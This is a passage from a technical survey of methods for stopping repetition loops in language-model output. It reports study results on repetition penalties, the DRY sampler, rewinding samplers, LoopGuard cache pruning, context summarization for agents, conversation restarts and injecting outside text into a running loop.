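Lazaridis and colleagues tested whether a multiplicative penalty strong enough to suppress loops would harm an unrelated task. They asked two Gemma 4 models, the small E4B and the larger 31B, to write a complete Rust program that displays live statistics from Ollama. They sampled 30 answers at each of three penalty settings, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Model | θ | Finished before the limit | Cut off but sound | Cut off, corrupted or doubtful |
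|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4B | 1.00 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| E4B | 1.15 | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| E4B | 1.30 | 8 | 0 | 22 |
| 31B | 1.00, 1.15 and 1.30 | 30 each | 0 | 0 |

At least 20 of E4B's 22 cut-off answers at 1.30 contained invented names or other code that would not compile. In one, the model replaced Rust's standard `writeln!` command with `writable!`, which does not exist. The same setting garbled its refusals, producing sentences such as "I cannot help with thus".

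Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the correct token below an unused alternative, or out of the set that top-p keeps. Further attempts to correct the code then exposed more of the ordinary vocabulary to the penalty. The 31B model may have preferred the correct tokens by a wider margin, but the researchers did not measure this. They used only one programming prompt, so a penalty of 1.15 may not be safe for E4B on other tasks.

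### Penalties that stop growing

A fixed penalty can end a loop only if it exceeds the next loop token's score advantage over the alternatives. As calculated earlier, the score of a loop token with a probability of 0.9999 must fall by 9.2 to reach even odds. Hosted services usually cap presence penalties at 2. A multiplicative penalty of 1.3 lowers a score of 25 by 5.8, which is enough to end a loop that has just started but not this one.

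A frequency penalty grows with every copy of the repeated text. At α = 0.5, it passes 9.2 after 19 copies if the token occurs once per copy and the alternative token has not appeared. But if the software counts only the last 64 tokens, the penalty soon stops growing.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested presence and frequency penalties on eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They placed up to 200 copies of a sentence or a line of structured text in the context and calculated whether the loop was locked, meaning that top-p sampling at 0.9 allowed only the token that continued the repetition. In ten of the models, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of the loops locked through the last ten copies. A frequency penalty of 0.5 counted over 64 tokens left 56% to 99% locked. When the frequency penalty counted the whole context, none stayed locked.

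However, a penalty on the whole context also keeps growing for words the text needs. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that in long reasoning, common tokens such as spaces and periods eventually become almost unusable, and the text becomes incoherent. In one run with a frequency penalty of 0.3, the reasoning model QwQ-32B repeated a token until its penalty was too high, then started repeating another.

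Chen and Wang measured the damage that penalties do to lists, tables and other structured text. For Llama-3.1-8B, a frequency penalty of only 0.1 over 4,096 tokens cut the number of outputs that looped until the length limit from 54 to 7 out of 360. But the average share of requested items that the model produced fell from 66% to 43%.

### How DRY works

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes continuing a copied passage rather than reusing a word. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and several programs for running models locally include it. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition and the first controlled tests.

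At each step, the software compares the end of the text with everything before it, or with a set number of recent tokens. For each candidate next token, it finds the longest passage at the end of the text that also occurred earlier and was followed there by that candidate. If this match has a length of n tokens and n is at least the allowed length L, the software changes the candidate's score:

z′ = z − λ × β^(n − L)

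All other scores stay the same. In their main tests, Weidmann and colleagues used a multiplier λ of 0.8, a base β of 1.75 and an allowed length L of 2, and compared the last 1,024 tokens.

Suppose a model has already written the crater sentence quoted earlier and now starts it again with "The South Crater is located on". If each word is one token, the match is six tokens long. The first copy continued with "the", so the penalty subtracts 0.8 × 1.75⁴, or about 7.5, from that word's logit. If "the" had a 99% chance before the penalty, it now has about 5%.

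| Length of match | Penalty on the next copied token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 23 |
| 10 | 70 |

The variable name in the earlier example gets no penalty after `return`, because it has not followed `return` earlier in the text. In the extra line `total = total + tax`, the plus sign gets a penalty of 1.4, but it can easily still be chosen if the model gave it a high probability before the penalty.

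DRY also has sequence breakers, which by default are tokens containing a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. A match cannot extend across a breaker, and DRY never penalizes the breakers themselves. These rules protect formatting such as speaker names and bullet points. When Weidmann and colleagues removed the breakers in a test on structured text, the share of steps in which DRY penalized a token that the format required rose from 1.2% to 28.4%.

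### Tests of DRY

Weidmann and colleagues compared DRY with other methods on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 16,566 outputs from nine types of prompt. Their main measure was the share of generated tokens that extended a copy of at least four earlier tokens. This share was 12.4% without any penalty, 6.5% with DRY, 8.3% with the multiplicative penalty, 9.7% with the frequency penalty and 11.2% with the presence penalty. It was 12.1% with a placebo that penalized random tokens as often as DRY intervened, so DRY's effect came from matching repeated sequences.

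They then tested larger models, including Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The table combines its repetition results with its scores on MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

| Method | Tokens extending a copy | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.8% | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 6.5% | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
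| N-gram blocking | 3.5% | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 4.2% | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

In blind comparisons of outputs from Qwen2.5-7B, human readers judged DRY better than no penalty at avoiding loops in 48% of cases and worse in 7%, with no clear difference in fluency or formatting. They preferred DRY's formatting to that of a multiplicative penalty of 1.15 in 64% of cases, and the reverse in 8%.

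These results are weaker evidence about runaway loops than they appear. The outputs in the main test were at most 256 tokens long, and the main measure counts exactly what DRY penalizes, including legitimate repetition. DRY raised the average length of text before a loop only from 100 to 107 tokens, while the multiplicative penalty raised it to 137.

Chen and Wang found that DRY did much more harm in reasoning tasks. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 91.9% on GSM8K and from 83.0% to 68.8% on the harder MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 5.1 and 11.4 points, respectively. Mathematical derivations constantly reuse expressions, and DRY penalizes even short matches. In one case, Qwen derived (a + 5)(b + 2) correctly but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer.

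The difference from the 70B result may come from model size and the harder problems. Chen and Wang also compared the last 4,096 tokens rather than 1,024, but this explains only part of the difference, because Qwen still scored 9.2 points below normal on MATH-500 with the shorter range. DRY is therefore not a safe default for small reasoning models.

It also interferes when a user asks for repetition. On tasks such as copying a sentence five times or repeating a chorus, both models' success rates fell from more than 90% to about 10%.

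### Loops that slip past the breakers

Sequence breakers also limit how large DRY's penalty can get. If a loop never has more than g tokens in a row without a breaker, the longest possible match is g − 1 tokens, however many times the loop repeats. With the usual settings, the penalty cannot exceed 4.3 for g = 6, 7.5 for g = 7 or 13.1 for g = 8.

Chen and Wang tested the effect by inserting colons into repeated sentences at a fixed interval, g. Of the loops that were locked under top-p alone, DRY left 61% locked when g was 6, but only 0.2% when g was 8. In freely generated text from six models, all 199 loops that occurred with DRY had a g of 7 or less. Short lines, JSON records and quoted dialogue have a g in this range, and most loops occurred in structured text.

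One addition to DRY counts how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, ignoring sequence breakers. From the second recurrence, it applies a penalty of 0.8 × 3^(c − 2), where c is the count, so the penalty rises from 0.8 to 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 150 loops ran to the length limit with DRY alone, and none did with the count added.

Using the count without DRY's match-length penalty left one such loop and returned mathematical accuracy to about its normal level. It also restored roughly half of the copying ability that DRY had removed. However, four of the five models produced fewer of the requested list items than with DRY, though still more than with no penalty. The count alone looks like the better choice for reasoning.

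Ginart and colleagues' penalty uses the rules of a file-compression algorithm to find tokens that add little new information, and lowers their scores. They report that open reasoning models with this penalty could use greedy decoding without loops or loss of capability, while frequency and multiplicative penalties left loops in up to 4% of outputs or more.

### Loops that change their wording

A model can keep looping under DRY by changing a few tokens. When Chen and Wang's tasks required a fixed note in every record, the models inserted extra spaces into later copies, so they no longer matched the earlier ones. Adding the count to DRY also turned a few verbatim loops into near-copies, although the total share of repetitive outputs fell.

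DRY can miss list-collapse loops for the same reason. In the constellation list from Gemma 4, "49. Volans" follows "48. Volans". If the number, the period and the name are one token each, only the period before the name matches the previous entry. One token is below DRY's allowed length, so "Volans" gets no penalty however often it recurs. A frequency penalty does penalize this loop because it counts the name itself. At α = 0.5, it lowers the score of the 41st "Volans" by 20 points.

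Self-correction loops are harder to stop with a penalty because their wording keeps changing. The 48 long runs of Gemma 4's 26B version described earlier had no penalty. Lazaridis and colleagues repeated them with a multiplicative penalty of 1.15, and ran the 31B version 48 times with the penalty and 48 times without it.

| Model | θ | Verbatim loop | List collapse | Endless self-correction | Ended naturally |
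|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B | 1.00 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B | 1.15 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 29 |
| 31B | 1.00 | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B | 1.15 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 18 |

The penalty helped the 26B model considerably, so lowering the scores of used words can sometimes end a self-correction loop. With the 31B model, it eliminated 20 verbatim loops but produced only two more finished answers, because most of the failures took another form. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that these models are stuck on facts they cannot recall, such as the title of one episode, and a repetition penalty cannot supply those facts.

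## Resetting, shortening or summarizing the context

Changing the temperature or adding a penalty leaves the repeated text in the context, where it keeps making another copy likely. Deleting the copies makes another one less likely. Suppose the copies have raised the probability of each token in a 10-token loop from 0.9 to 0.9999. With plain sampling at temperature 1, the loop has only a 0.1% chance of breaking in the next cycle. If the software deletes all but the first copy and the probability returns to 0.9, that chance rises to 65%.

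Deleting the history can also make a model repeat itself, because the history often contains the information that prevents repetition. An agent, which works through a task by calling tools and reading their results, has no record of what it has already tried except its context. If a reset removes that record, the agent may try the same things again.

Rewinding the output and editing the model's attention cache require control over the software that runs the model. Developers who use a hosted model can still shorten or summarize the conversation history between calls, and any user can start a new conversation.

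### Rewinding and choosing again

Rewinding removes the least text. The software goes back to the point where an unwanted passage began and picks a different token. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built a sampler of this kind to suppress phrases that models overuse, such as "voice barely above a whisper", rather than loops. It stores each token along with the probabilities the model computed at that step, and checks the growing text against a ban list. When it finds a banned phrase, it returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again:

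p′ = p × 10^(−10s)

The ban strength, s, runs from 0 to 1. At 0.2, the sampler divides the banned token's probability by 100, which brings a token at 0.99 down to even odds with a single alternative at 0.01. At 0.4, the reduction is large enough to bring a token at 0.9999 down to even odds with a single alternative at 0.0001. The sampler applies a min-p cutoff only after this reduction, so the cutoff no longer removes the alternatives as it does in an ordinary loop. If the model picks the same token again, the sampler keeps the phrase, because otherwise it could rewind forever.

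To use this method on loops, a developer would replace the ban list with a loop detector and rewind to the start of the second copy. The context would then contain only one copy, so a mild reduction might be enough. Choosing how far back to rewind is harder, because looping runs often repeat the same ideas well before they repeat the same words. A rewind to the first exact repeat can therefore leave the failed reasoning in place, and even a stronger model may then continue the loop, as the teacher model described earlier did.

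Paech and colleagues report that their sampler reduced generation speed by 69% to 96%, because a long ban list can trigger hundreds of rewinds in one output. Escaping a loop should take far fewer rewinds. With the detectors described earlier, each rewind out of a 10-token loop would discard about 20 to 210 tokens. However, a chat service that displays text as the model writes it would have to delete words the user has already seen.

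### Pruning the attention cache

Software can also hide part of the output from the model without changing the text, by deleting entries from the key-value cache. This cache stores two vectors for each earlier token in each attention head, so the model does not have to recompute the whole context at every step. The key determines how much weight the token receives when the model processes later tokens, and the value is the information passed on to them. Once a token's entry is deleted, later steps can no longer attend to that token.

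Many systems already delete cache entries to save memory. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, and StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Neither rule is suited to breaking a loop, because H2O keeps the repeated copies when they attract attention and StreamingLLM keeps them because they are recent.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, explain why a loop can stay stable once it has formed. Many current models calculate the attention score between the current token, t, and an earlier token, i, like this:

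s(t, i) = Σⱼ q(t)ⱼᵀ R(ωⱼ(t − i)) k(i)ⱼ

q is the current token's query vector and k is the earlier token's key, both split into pairs of numbers indexed by j. R rotates each pair by an angle that depends only on the distance t − i. In a loop with a period of P tokens, q(t) is close to q(t − P) and k(i) is close to k(i − P). The distance between t − P and i − P is also t − i, so s(t, i) ≈ s(t − P, i − P). The model therefore weighs the copies almost exactly as it did one cycle earlier. The researchers also suggest that small disturbances die out, but this relies on an assumption about the network that they don't prove.

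LoopGuard watches the last 256 generated tokens and intervenes in four steps:

1. It looks for at least two of three warning signs: distinct tokens make up less than 20% of the window, the text compresses to less than 12% of its size, or the top token's probability has stayed above 0.9 for about six steps in a row.
2. It checks that the problem persists, either because almost nothing new has appeared for several steps or because the end of the text matches itself at a short interval.
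3. It rebuilds the cache within a fixed budget, which was 1,024 tokens in the tests. It keeps the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of older text and a sample of recent text without the repeated blocks.
4. It resumes generation and waits at least 32 tokens before intervening again. If the loop soon returns, it keeps less of the recent text.

### Loop rates with LoopGuard

The researchers tested two small models on 500 prompts designed to cause loops. In 300 of them, the model had to extract names from long, repetitive news transcripts into JSON. In the other 200, it had to interpret a story, correct itself, expand the interpretation and repeat. All runs used greedy decoding with a limit of 2,500 tokens.

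| Task and model | Full cache | StreamingLLM | H2O | LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name extraction, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Name extraction, Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Repeated interpretation, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| Repeated interpretation, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.7% | 98.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

Pruning at the right moment mattered more than pruning often. A version that pruned all the time intervened 12.5 times per output and still left 80% of outputs looping. A version that relied only on the top token's probability left 35% looping, because models also assign high probability to predictable formatting. The full version intervened 4.8 times per output on average, mostly between tokens 800 and 1,300. One pruning therefore rarely stopped the looping for good, and the low loop rates came from pruning again each time the model relapsed.

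The tests provide less evidence about the quality of what the model wrote afterwards. A run counted as a loop only if it was repetitive and came within 20 tokens of the limit. With LoopGuard, the average output was about 1,300 to 1,450 tokens, but Xu and colleagues don't report whether the extracted names were correct. In the interpretation task, the prompt required endless repetition, so a model that stopped early was also ignoring its instructions.

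LoopGuard scored 53.6 on questions about long documents, compared with 50.5 for the full cache, 33.7 for H2O and 21.1 for StreamingLLM. This result is inconclusive because answers to such questions are usually a few words long, and LoopGuard never intervenes in the first 64 generated tokens.

The main risk is that the model loses parts of its task. The prompts averaged about 3,900 and 5,400 tokens, so a 1,024-token cache can hold only a fraction of each. The 32 protected tokens cover roughly half of the instruction in the researchers' name-extraction example. Loops with long periods may also escape detection. A repeated paragraph with more than 51 distinct tokens doesn't trigger the first warning sign. The researchers also acknowledge that LoopGuard may miss repetition that uses new words, as most self-correction loops do.

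### Append and replace rules

When a program feeds a model its own output, it needs a rule for building the next context. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, distinguishes two basic ones. If X(t) is the context at step t and Y(t) is the model's output, they are:

Append: X(t + 1) = X(t) + Y(t)

Replace: X(t + 1) = Y(t)

The plus sign means that the program adds the new text at the end, and this append rule keeps every copy of a repeated passage. A replace rule discards the earlier copies, but the model can still get stuck. If it responds to a text by reproducing it exactly, then under greedy decoding it will do the same at every later step.

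Long-running agents usually combine the two. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write the combined rule as follows, where a(t) is the agent's latest action, o(t) is the result and B is the maximum length:

z(t + 1) = z(t) + a(t) + o(t), if this is no longer than B

z(t + 1) = C(z(t) + a(t) + o(t)), otherwise

C is a method of shortening the text, such as dropping the oldest part or writing a summary. Each round of shortening starts from the text the previous round produced, so one bad summary can affect everything that follows.

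### Keeping only recent text

Dropping the oldest text is simple and takes little compute, but in a verbatim loop it removes the text from before the loop and keeps the repetition. A 1,000-token window can fill up with 100 copies of a 10-token loop, which pushes out even the user's request if the software doesn't protect it. A short window also weakens attempts to redirect the model because, as Kaplanski found, a process that drops old text also drops text inserted to change its course.

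Agents benefit more from recent text, which shows them where they are in a task. Min and colleagues ran the model MiniMax-M3 on 147 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which an agent operates simulated apps. With budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, keeping only recent text worked as well as summarizing or slightly better. Below that, at the tightest budget, the agent completed 72.8% of tasks with summaries but only 42.2% with recent text alone. Truncation does relatively little harm in AppWorld because the agent can look up forgotten information again. In a task where it cannot, dropping old text may permanently lose essential facts.

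Recent text also helped the agent recognize that it had finished. The researchers sampled the agent's next action at the last decision of each run, using different versions of the history. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 77% of samples with recent text and 45% with a summary, compared with 67% with the full history. An agent that doesn't realize it has finished keeps working and may repeat completed steps.

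### Summaries and forgotten work

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *DeLoop* that summarizing the context made agents repeat themselves much more often, even though a summary can keep old facts while removing repeated wording. They tested Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which adapts programming problems so that an agent solves them through a series of tool calls. They counted a run as looping if the agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result even once. In one run, an agent counting groups of servers made the same search three times because it had not marked the server it found as visited.

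Whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, the software kept the task and the six latest messages and had the same model summarize everything in between. The table compares this with other ways of handling the history.

| History available to the agent | Runs with a repeated call | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 24,300 |
| Retrieval of relevant old entries | 42.7% | 27.7% | 26,100 |
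| Standard summary | 57.3% | 25.1% | 23,900 |
| Summary with a list of past actions ("action ledger") | 62.7% | 23.3% | 24,500 |
| Recent text only | 65.3% | 18.0% | 34,800 |

Summarizing the context saved almost no tokens overall because the agent took extra steps, which used up nearly all the tokens saved. Keeping only recent text increased total token use by more than 40%.

To test whether forgetting caused the repeats, the researchers took 300 points in these runs and sampled the agent's next action with and without the record of its latest completed call. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Many of these repeats therefore happen because the earlier call has disappeared from the agent's context, not because the agent is in a self-reinforcing loop.

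Agents repeated a call much less often when the context contained a record of it, and the wording of the record hardly mattered. At 150 points where an agent had looped, it repeated the call in 43.3% of samples with no record, 15.3% with the original record and 16.5% with a one-line statement in the summary. A summary that reliably listed completed actions should therefore prevent many repeats. In full runs, however, 52% to 63% still contained a repeated call, even with summaries designed to do this. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to use a record they have. In support of this, a quarter of the runs with standard summaries repeated a call that was still in the context word for word. But the extra repeats, compared with runs that kept the full history, were of calls that the software had summarized, so incomplete or inaccurate summaries probably contributed too.

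A list of past actions may keep a loop going by giving the model a pattern to copy. This would fit the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which repeated calls in 64% of runs with a structured record of its actions, 47% with an ordinary summary and 34% with the full history. But a similar record slightly reduced repeats in Qwen3-8B, so the evidence is mixed.

The problem also affects larger models, but not all models. On the tasks long enough to trigger a summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated a call in 62% of runs with summaries and 33% without them. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of runs with or without summaries.

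Summaries can also make an agent retry things that have already failed. Min and colleagues restored the same AppWorld state at 590 points where the software had summarized the history, then let the agent continue from either the summary or the original text. With the summary, the next action failed or was refused by the app in about 11 more cases per 100. The agent also repeated more lookups, mostly from the second action onward.

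A single success rate can hide this damage. Under strong compression, the agent failed in some runs on tasks that it had previously solved every time. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) also reports that repeated compression makes results less consistent before it makes tasks unsolvable for the agent.

Better instructions for the summarizer can recover some of the loss. Min and colleagues counted how many failed or repeated actions each candidate summary added over the next few steps, then used these comparisons to rewrite the summarizing prompt. The new prompt outperformed other compression methods on AppWorld. It also worked with a different model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which solved more tasks with these summaries than with its full history.

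### Temperature or summaries for terminal agents

Summarizing the context may work better when an agent is getting stuck than as a routine way to save space. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied agents that keep repeating the same or equivalent actions without making progress. They compared summarizing the history with adaptive temperature, which makes the choice of actions more random.

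| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Both methods helped the Qwen model more than Klear. Adaptive temperature removed 40% of Qwen's loops and 14% of Klear's, while summaries removed 30% and 8%. In each model, the loop rates under the two methods differed by only about 1.5 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce with a few hundred runs per setting.

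The methods differed more in task success than in how much they reduced loops. Adaptive temperature reduced loops slightly more, but the researchers prefer summaries because they preserved accuracy better in strong models. This trade-off varied between models, so a developer should measure both task success and loops before choosing a method.

Their warning signal is the entropy of the agent's actions, which they calculate from the probabilities of the tokens in each action. Low entropy means the model assigns nearly all the probability to one action. Entropy began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition started. *TIDE* (2026) also found very low entropy in looping steps and attributes most loops to overconfidence.

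Duan and colleagues detect the decline during a run by using a Mann–Whitney U test to compare recent entropy values with baseline values from runs that didn't loop. The test pairs every recent value with every baseline value and counts how often the recent one is lower. With 20 recent values and 100 baseline values, there are 2,000 pairs, and the recent value should be lower in about 1,000 of them if nothing has changed. If it is lower in 1,700, the count is almost five standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

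That calculation treats the values as independent, but consecutive turns in a run resemble one another. A monitor that repeats the test at every turn also has many chances to raise a false alarm. Developers would therefore need to set the alarm threshold using real runs rather than rely on the usual significance level.

The benefit of summaries here seems to conflict with the CodeGym results because the two studies deal with somewhat different problems. A summary written when an agent is becoming fixated can remove the text that sustains the fixation, while one triggered only by length also erases the records of agents that were working normally. Temperature also had a different effect, since more randomness can break a fixation but cannot restore a lost record. In CodeGym, raising a constant temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the share of runs with a repeated call from 57% to 63%, though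 it also raised the share of solved tasks from 25% to 29%.

### Starting afresh with one complete prompt

A new conversation removes everything except what the user carries over. The best evidence for this method comes from research on a related problem, that models become unreliable as a conversation goes on, whether or not they repeat themselves. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one math problem, for example, the user first asked how long it would take to make snowballs, and later gave the number made per hour and the rate of melting.

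Across six types of task, the performance of 15 models fell by an average of 39% when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns rather than all at once. When the researchers listed the pieces in one fresh prompt, the models reached 95.1% of their original performance. The pieces therefore contained nearly all the necessary information, and the models' difficulty came from receiving it over several turns.

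Two further tests show why a fresh start works better than a reminder. The researchers left the old conversation in place and restated all the information, either in a final extra turn or at every turn. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one prompt | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces gathered in one fresh prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
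| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece at a time, all restated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Models scored 14 to 18 points higher with a fresh prompt than with a final reminder containing the same information, so the old conversation itself hurt performance. Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details, answered in full too early and then relied on that answer even after new information contradicted it. As in a loop, the model's earlier output kept influencing what came next, but the errors varied from run to run instead of settling into a repeated pattern.

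The models mainly became less consistent. The score in a model's best runs fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Lowering the temperature hardly helped. Even with the temperature set to 0 for both the model and the simulated user, a gap of about 30 points remained, because one different word early in a conversation can change the rest of it.

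The researchers advise users to start a new chat when a conversation goes wrong, and to ask the old one first to "consolidate everything I've told you so far". This wording asks for the user's requirements rather than the model's conclusions, so it is less likely than a general summary to carry the model's wrong assumptions into the new chat. Users should check the response for missing details before they paste it.

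Later work disagrees about the cause of the problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misread what users intend rather than lack the ability to do the task. Their method for correcting these misreadings considerably reduced the loss in performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer a request given piecemeal over a conversation as they would answer a complete prompt. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-prompt performance, which would make many resets unnecessary. Chen, Wu and Leskovec also note that even leading models still had the problem in 2026.

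### Restarts that lead back to the loop

Xu and colleagues ran each of their loop-inducing prompts three times with greedy decoding and got identical outputs. Restarting a greedy run can therefore break the loop only if the prompt, the model or the sampling settings also change.

With random sampling, how much a restart helps depends on how loops are distributed across prompts. Suppose 5% of all runs loop. If every prompt has a 5% chance of looping, one restart reduces the failure rate to 0.25%. If 5% of prompts always loop and the others never do, restarts don't reduce the rate at all. The overall loop rate is the same in both cases, so a developer needs to run the same prompts several times to tell which case applies before relying on restarts.

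Some prompts are prone to repeated failure. If every attempt had the same chance of ending naturally as the long runs of Gemma 4's 26B version without a penalty (14 in 48), a user would need 3.4 attempts on average to get a finished answer, which might still be wrong. Neither a restart nor a penalty can supply a fact the model doesn't know, but asking for a shorter list or allowing blank entries might keep it from getting stuck.

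Restarting an agent leaves its files, accounts and half-finished changes as they were. Without a record of them, the new agent may repeat an action that should happen only once, such as sending a message. The new prompt should therefore list completed actions and failed attempts, or the software should reset the environment along with the context.

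## Injecting outside text or noise into a running loop

A developer can also try to break a loop by having the software inject outside text into the context, such as a paragraph on another subject or the opening words of a new scene. Unlike a reset, an injection leaves the earlier copies of the repeated text in place, so they can still lead the model back into the loop.

Whether injecting text is useful depends on how much text it takes to break the loop and whether the model is still out of it many steps later. Kaplanski measured both by injecting different amounts of text and recording the model's response.

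### Measuring a change of course

Kaplanski used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, at a temperature of 0.8. In the main experiment, a program asked the model to continue a text, added the output to the end of the context and repeated this for 30 steps of up to 120 tokens each. At step 15, the program injected a passage. These passages ranged from 5 to 400 tokens at first and went up to 3,000 in later experiments.

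The runs tended to settle into a style, such as sentimental narrative or technical tutorial, and return to it after small disturbances, so Kaplanski calls these patterns attractor-like. They are looser than verbatim loops, so the same doses may not have the same effect on a model that is repeating one sentence.

Kaplanski compared runs by using a second model to turn the last 4,000 characters of the context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content. An algorithm then sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters. A run's end state was the cluster it was in at the last step.

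Random sampling can make two runs end differently even if nobody disturbs them. Kaplanski therefore paired each disturbed run with two undisturbed runs from the same starting text. One served as the comparison for the disturbed run. The two undisturbed runs diverged from each other 34.7% of the time, and this rate of divergence through sampling alone is the stochastic floor.

### How much text it takes

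The injected text came from late in a different run, so it resembled something the model might have written. Each row of the table covers 200 disturbed runs.

| Injected tokens | Ended in a different cluster from the control | Difference from the stochastic floor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 7 points |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16 points |
| 80 | 57.5% | 23 points |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27 points |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32 points |

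Injecting about 40 tokens, or two sentences, was enough to give half the runs a different end state, but about 35% would have ended differently by chance. Even 400 tokens changed the outcome of only about a third of the runs beyond that baseline.

The estimate of 40 tokens is also imprecise. Three statistical methods gave 36, 41 and 52 tokens. The uncertainty interval was wide, from 8.5 to 242 tokens, mainly because the starting texts came from only five groups of prompts.

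### Whether the change lasts

In the main experiment, the program kept only the last 12,000 characters of context (roughly 3,000 tokens), so new output pushed the injected text out within 10 to 15 steps. The model could then drift back to its earlier style. A run counts as a durable escape here if it changed cluster at the injection and was outside its original cluster at the end. Kaplanski reports durable escape in about 36% of the main experiment's runs at 400 tokens.

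Kaplanski then repeated the experiment with the full history.

| Injected tokens | Changed cluster at the injection | Outside the original cluster at the end | Still in the same new cluster at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

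Durable escape passed 50% near 400 tokens and levelled off at roughly 75% to 80% from 1,500 tokens. The stricter test in the last column matters to someone who wants to steer a run toward a particular subject, but breaking a loop only requires leaving it. The dip at 2,000 tokens mostly disappeared when Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps.

These results suggest that an escape lasts longer if the injected text stays in the context, but the evidence at 400 tokens is weak. The context held about 10,000 characters before the injection, so the 12,000-character limit had not yet removed anything when the new text arrived. The same share of runs should therefore have changed cluster at that moment with or without the limit. But the share was 68% with the full history and 35% (69 of 200) in Kaplanski's breakdown of the limited runs.

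Of those 69 runs, 56 ended outside their original cluster. That is about four in five of the runs that moved, the same proportion as with the full history, and 28% of all the runs, lower than the reported 36%. The most likely explanation is that the analyses used different sets of clusters, which would account for at least part of the apparent benefit of a longer memory. Kaplanski didn't test doses above 400 tokens with the limited context, so the two conditions can't be compared at the doses where the injection was most effective.

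### Which text moves a run

The content of the injection mattered more than its length. In a smaller test with 50 runs per condition, text from another run changed the end state in 54% of cases, an unrelated encyclopedia-style paragraph in 24% and a string of random words in 18%. The last two figures are below the stochastic floor of the main experiment, so there is no sign that unrelated text had any lasting effect. The rate stayed between 22% and 26% as the unrelated text grew from 20 to 400 tokens.

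Varied text also worked better than repeated text. A single output from another run was too short for the largest doses, so the program joined several outputs from different runs. When Kaplanski repeated one output to the same length, durable escape fell from 74–79% to 54–58%. Kaplanski suggests that repeated text is a clearer signal for the model to recover from. Varied text also offers more subjects to continue with, which could explain the result equally well.

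The timing of the injection made little difference when the model was continuing a text. The end state changed in 60% of runs after an injection at step 5, 54% at step 15 and 62% at step 25. In simulated conversations between a curious user and a helpful assistant, the rate fell from 78% at step 15 to 52% at step 25. The conversations may have become harder to redirect as they went on, but those disturbed at step 25 also had only four steps left to diverge.

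Unrelated text appeared to work much better in these conversations, where the end state changed 62% of the time after just five tokens were injected. But the rate didn't rise consistently with more tokens. It was 70% at 20 tokens and 58% at 400. Conversations may diverge more often than continued texts do even without injected text, in which case much of this effect is chance.

### When the injection becomes the whole context

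Injections seemed to work almost every time under the replace rule, which keeps only the model's latest output. Kaplanski tested one process that repeatedly paraphrased a text and another that repeatedly summarized and negated it. After an injection, 90% to 100% of these runs ended in a different cluster.

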